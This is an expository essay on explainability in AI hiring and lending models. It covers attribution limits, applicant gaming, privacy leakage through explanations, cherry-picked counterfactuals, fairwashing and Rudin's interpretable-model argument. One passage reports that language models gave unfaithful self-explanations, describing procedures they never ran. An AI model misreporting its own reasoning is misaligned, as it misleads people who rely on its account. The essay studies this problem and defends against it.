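They borrow an example about someone who thinks an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. To believe that it is a spider, the person needs to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. No single importance score for "wings" can express all this. A developer who sees such a score can try other changes, but an applicant may read it as a general rule about how the model treats the word.

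The employer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping one detailed record and writing different texts from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend explanations that people can question, so the employer could give the applicant two reasons at first and let them ask about others. Leaving the factors with the smallest effects out of the letter does little harm, but leaving out embarrassing ones does a lot. A convincing letter is still risky because an applicant who finds it satisfying has no reason to ask for more, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that this would happen often.

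### Disclosure, tailored applications and private data

An applicant who learns that the word "women's" lost her an interview can contest the decision. But an applicant who learns that "managed" adds 1.2 to his score can add the sentence "I managed to finish my degree". If the only other word that affects his score is "Python", this sentence raises his chance from 62% to 85%.

People tailor their applications even when they don't know the criteria. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 people. In a pilot, 278 freelancers applied for an event-planning job and rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 when the advert said an AI would assess them and 4.02 when it said a person would. The two groups may have differed to begin with, but controlled experiments had similar results.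 In one, people facing an AI also described themselves as more analytical than people who expected no assessment.

Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would assess them, but not what it would look for. Participants guessed that it would favour analytical people. Withholding the criteria therefore doesn't prevent applicants from tailoring their answers, and it may lead them to tailor those answers to a mistaken guess.

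*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that what applicants report becomes less useful for finding good matches as they differ more in their ability to tailor it. No screening rule avoids this, however complicated. An impressive application may come from a good worker or from someone good at writing applications, and the employer can't easily tell which.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that people can game a system mostly because its builders designed it badly. If a credit score really measures creditworthiness, people should have to become more creditworthy to improve it. This answer works well for a driving licence, which an applicant has to earn. It also works for "managed", because a model that rewards the word alone has a bug that the developer should fix.

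But the reply doesn't cover every useful predictor. Suppose applicants who attach a covering letter do better because they are keener on the job. Once the employer reveals this, everyone will attach one, and the letter will no longer predict who does better.

Disclosure can also expose people in the model's training data. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular person's record was in that data. If the screening model was trained on past applications, a manager could use this attack to infer that one of their staff had applied for a job elsewhere.

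Explanations help an attacker identify the texts a model was trained on, because the model is often more certain about those texts. Small changes to them then affect the output less, which shows in the attribution scores. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also describes an attack that measures the distance between an input and its counterfactual.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found that the methods' default settings could leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier research had reported. Adding noise to the scores, capping extreme values and hiding some scores cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The trade-off looks manageable, although the figures may differ for text.

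How much an explanation reveals should depend on who reads it. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better attribution methods tend to leak more private information, and a tool that displays the most influential training examples directly exposes the people described in them. A developer who already has permission to read past applications can use such a tool. The applicant can receive a ranking of words from her own application without exact scores. An auditor can see the rest in confidence, much as the EU ruling lets an authority or court examine trade secrets.

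### Removing gender information and keeping the evidence

Setting the number for "women's" to zero raises some women's scores. But the old value, −0.9, was also evidence that recruiters had tended to reject people who wrote the word. If the employer overwrites the old model, neither an auditor investigating past rejections nor a researcher studying the recruiters' behavior can examine it.

Erasing gender from a model's internal representations can also remove other information. For example, a researcher might want to know whether the same qualities predict good work among men and women. After the erasure, the representations may no longer contain the differences needed to answer this.

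The employer can avoid the loss by repairing a copy. It can keep the old model, the unedited applications and the applicants' sex in a separate file that recruiters and the screening model can't reach. It needs such a file anyway to compare how often it invites men and women. Deleting sex from all its records would make the model's unfairness harder to detect without making the model any fairer.

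This solution works less well for race in the EU, where Article 4a makes the employer delete race data once it has corrected the bias. The employer could keep the invitation rate for each group, which identifies nobody if the groups are large. But an outside auditor who arrives a year later can't use those rates to run a new test.

### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A lender can mislead an applicant with a true explanation. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation.

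Feature attributions also offer many options to choose from. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The team then took a network that sorted news sentences by topic and compared the 11 words that each of six methods ranked highest in each text.

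Feature agreement is the share of these words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same place. If one method ranks "women's", "managed" and "Python" in that order, and another ranks "managed", "Python" and "women's", their feature agreement is 100% but their rank agreement is zero. On the news texts, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Rank agreement is a strict measure, since moving one word can shift all the others, but even two closely related gradient methods had a feature agreement of only 61%.

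When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* replies that many methods measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the text in the same way and make the same comparison. This largely resolves the problem for a developer, who can choose the method that fits the question. But it doesn't protect a job applicant from an employer that chooses whichever question makes the employer look best.

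Some disagreement also comes from flaws in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences, such as 20 full stops and commas in random order with random labels, so explanations should not have favoured any position or symbol on average. Yet on ModernBERT, a plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, and integrated gradients tended to favour full stops over commas. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, so a developer has some reason to distrust an outlier. Agreement is weaker evidence that methods are reliable, because they can share a bias. For the same reason, training models so that explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does, may make explanations more consistent without making them more faithful.

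When a model writes text, people must also choose whether to explain one word or the whole output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that each new word depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written. Suppose an employer's model reads a job application and writes "She lacks experience, so reject her". An attribution for "reject" may correctly point to "lacks experience". If the employer asks which words in the application led to the whole sentence, the answer may be "women's".

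Asking the model to produce its own attribution doesn't solve the problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested this with three language models that judged whether two records described the same thing. None of the models ran a formal attribution method. Llama-3.1-8B described different procedures for different records, including word similarity, a version of LIME or SHAP, and scoring everything zero.

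An employer can also change the explanation by changing the model, even if each explanation is faithful to its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. The attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between a decision-tree model and a linear one.

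Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get a more convenient explanation without changing the model: switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it gives a welcome answer. In their example of a refused credit application, one counterfactual method changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. Goethals and colleagues add that this variety can help people if they receive several explanations instead of one.

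Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who avoids counterfactuals that mention sex, relationship or marital status. They used census data and a method whose answers vary between runs. The auditor knew the provider's model, method and stated rule for choosing counterfactuals. If the stated rule was to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see the deception. If it was to report the one with the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases revealed the deception, and only eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has about a 43% chance of missing it.

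Even with more data, random variation can hide a provider's deliberate choice. Hinns and colleagues ran the method many times with and without the forbidden features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the version without them needed fewer changes on average. They therefore recommend requiring providers to commit to a standard, reproducible procedure in advance, instead of trying to detect cheating afterwards.

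If an auditor can run the model, it is simpler to test its decisions directly, for example by swapping "women's" for "men's". Bordt and colleagues argue that this is usually better than testing the provider's explanations. It also guards against fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one version, in which a provider builds a second model that makes nearly the same predictions as the unfair one and shows the auditor the second model's explanations. The applicant usually can't run the model, so a fixed procedure matters most to her.

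### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not explaining black boxes at all. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can understand directly. Her argument has four main premises:

1. An explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then be a copy of the model.
2. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful.
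3. Interpretable models are often just as accurate.
4. In high-stakes decisions, building one costs less than living with a flawed model.

The premise that explanations can't be completely faithful applies to simple models that imitate a black box. If such a model agrees with the black box on 90% of predictions, it is wrong about the other 10%. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "Without 'women's' the chance would have been 75%" is exactly true, even if the model is a very large network. The remaining objection is that the employer can choose which true explanation to give.

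Interpretable models supply faithful explanations, at least when people understand what the inputs mean. Anyone can read the five numbers in the job model. But readers can't tell from the −0.6 for "softball" that the word is a proxy, and an employer choosing between two equally accurate interpretable models can still pick the one whose reasons look better.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from data that are already in meaningful categories. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from one Florida county. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. An interpretable model can still discriminate. The first rule explicitly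 treats young men differently from young women, and an employer that used such a rule to hire people would be breaking the law.

The premise about cost is convincing for a decision such as bail, where a mistake can keep someone in prison. It may be less convincing for a small employer, which would probably buy a model anyway.

Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

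Text is harder than crime records because single words are poor categories, as "managed" shows. Concept bottleneck models try to solve this by turning a text x into scores c for named concepts, and then using only those scores to make the prediction y:

c = φ(x), y = ψ(c).

Suppose a new screening model scores an application 0.9 for "has led a team" and 1.0 for "has used Python". With the old weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and the same starting value of −0.3, the total is −0.3 + 1.08 + 0.8 = 1.58, which gives a chance of 83%. "I managed to finish my degree" should now score close to zero on leading a team. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) gives "personal threats" and "irony or sarcasm" as possible concepts for a hate-speech classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several systems in which a language model proposes or refines the concepts, so people no longer need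 to write the whole list themselves.

Recent work finds two sources of accuracy loss. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a concept layer may discard useful information that no concept on the list covers. Developers can let more information through, but then the explanation may stop being faithful. If the score for "has led a team" is 0.93 for men and 0.91 for equally experienced women, the second stage could use the last digit to tell men from women. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that using strict yes-or-no concepts and training the two stages separately makes this leakage much less likely but reduces accuracy considerably. That evidence concerns image classifiers, but the same leakage can happen with text.

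The strongest evidence for Rudin comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around more than 33,000 named concepts. A layer near the output adds up the concepts' contributions to each possible next word, so developers can see exactly how much each concept contributed and strengthen or weaken it. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer imposed a small penalty that did not grow with the model. Larger models also recognised the concepts more accurately and passed more of their predictions through them.

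Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because the other models also had more training. It does show that an interpretable language model can be useful.

But Steerling-8B is interpretable in a narrower sense than a list of three rules. A large network still computes how strongly each concept is present in a text, and people can't follow those calculations. Part of each prediction also depends on unnamed features. An auditor would have to use word swaps to check whether the model scores "has led a team" the same way for a woman's experience as for a man's.

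Rudin's ban would therefore be hard to apply to hiring from text, because whether an interpretable model performs equally well depends on the employer's own job applications. Her milder proposal is practical now. An employer could train a concept model on the same applications, compare it with the black box and publish the difference. If the black box were only one percentage point more accurate, it would be difficult to defend.

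Rudin's solution may also suit justification better than discovery, because a concept model with a fixed list of concepts can't name a pattern that isn't on the list. She argues, however, that an interpretable model can find the same hidden patterns as a black box if its builders make it flexible enough. The employer could screen applicants with a concept model and separately search the applications for new concepts.

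### Where the purposes agree

Debugging and bias detection need many of the same tools. A developer who replaces "managed to finish" with "finished" and an auditor who replaces "women's" with "men's" are running the same kind of test. They can share the records, the saved model and the software that edits the text. They may still need different attribution methods, since Wang and colleagues found that a method's faithfulness score is a poor predictor of how well it detects bias.

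A pattern that looks like a discovery can also turn out to be a fault in the model. Gilpin and colleagues describe a breast-cancer classifier that had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner. Rudin describes an X-ray network that picked up the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. A researcher might at first take either pattern for a medical finding. The researcher would check this as a developer would, by changing only the resolution or covering only the word and seeing whether the prediction changes.

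One pattern can matter for several purposes. Gilpin and colleagues mention Amazon's recruiting tool, which was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and learned to prefer male candidates. This preference was a bug for the developers, and for an auditor it would have been evidence of discrimination. A researcher could have used it as a clue to how the company had hired in the past. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool, but a researcher would still have needed the old applications and hiring decisions to follow up that clue.
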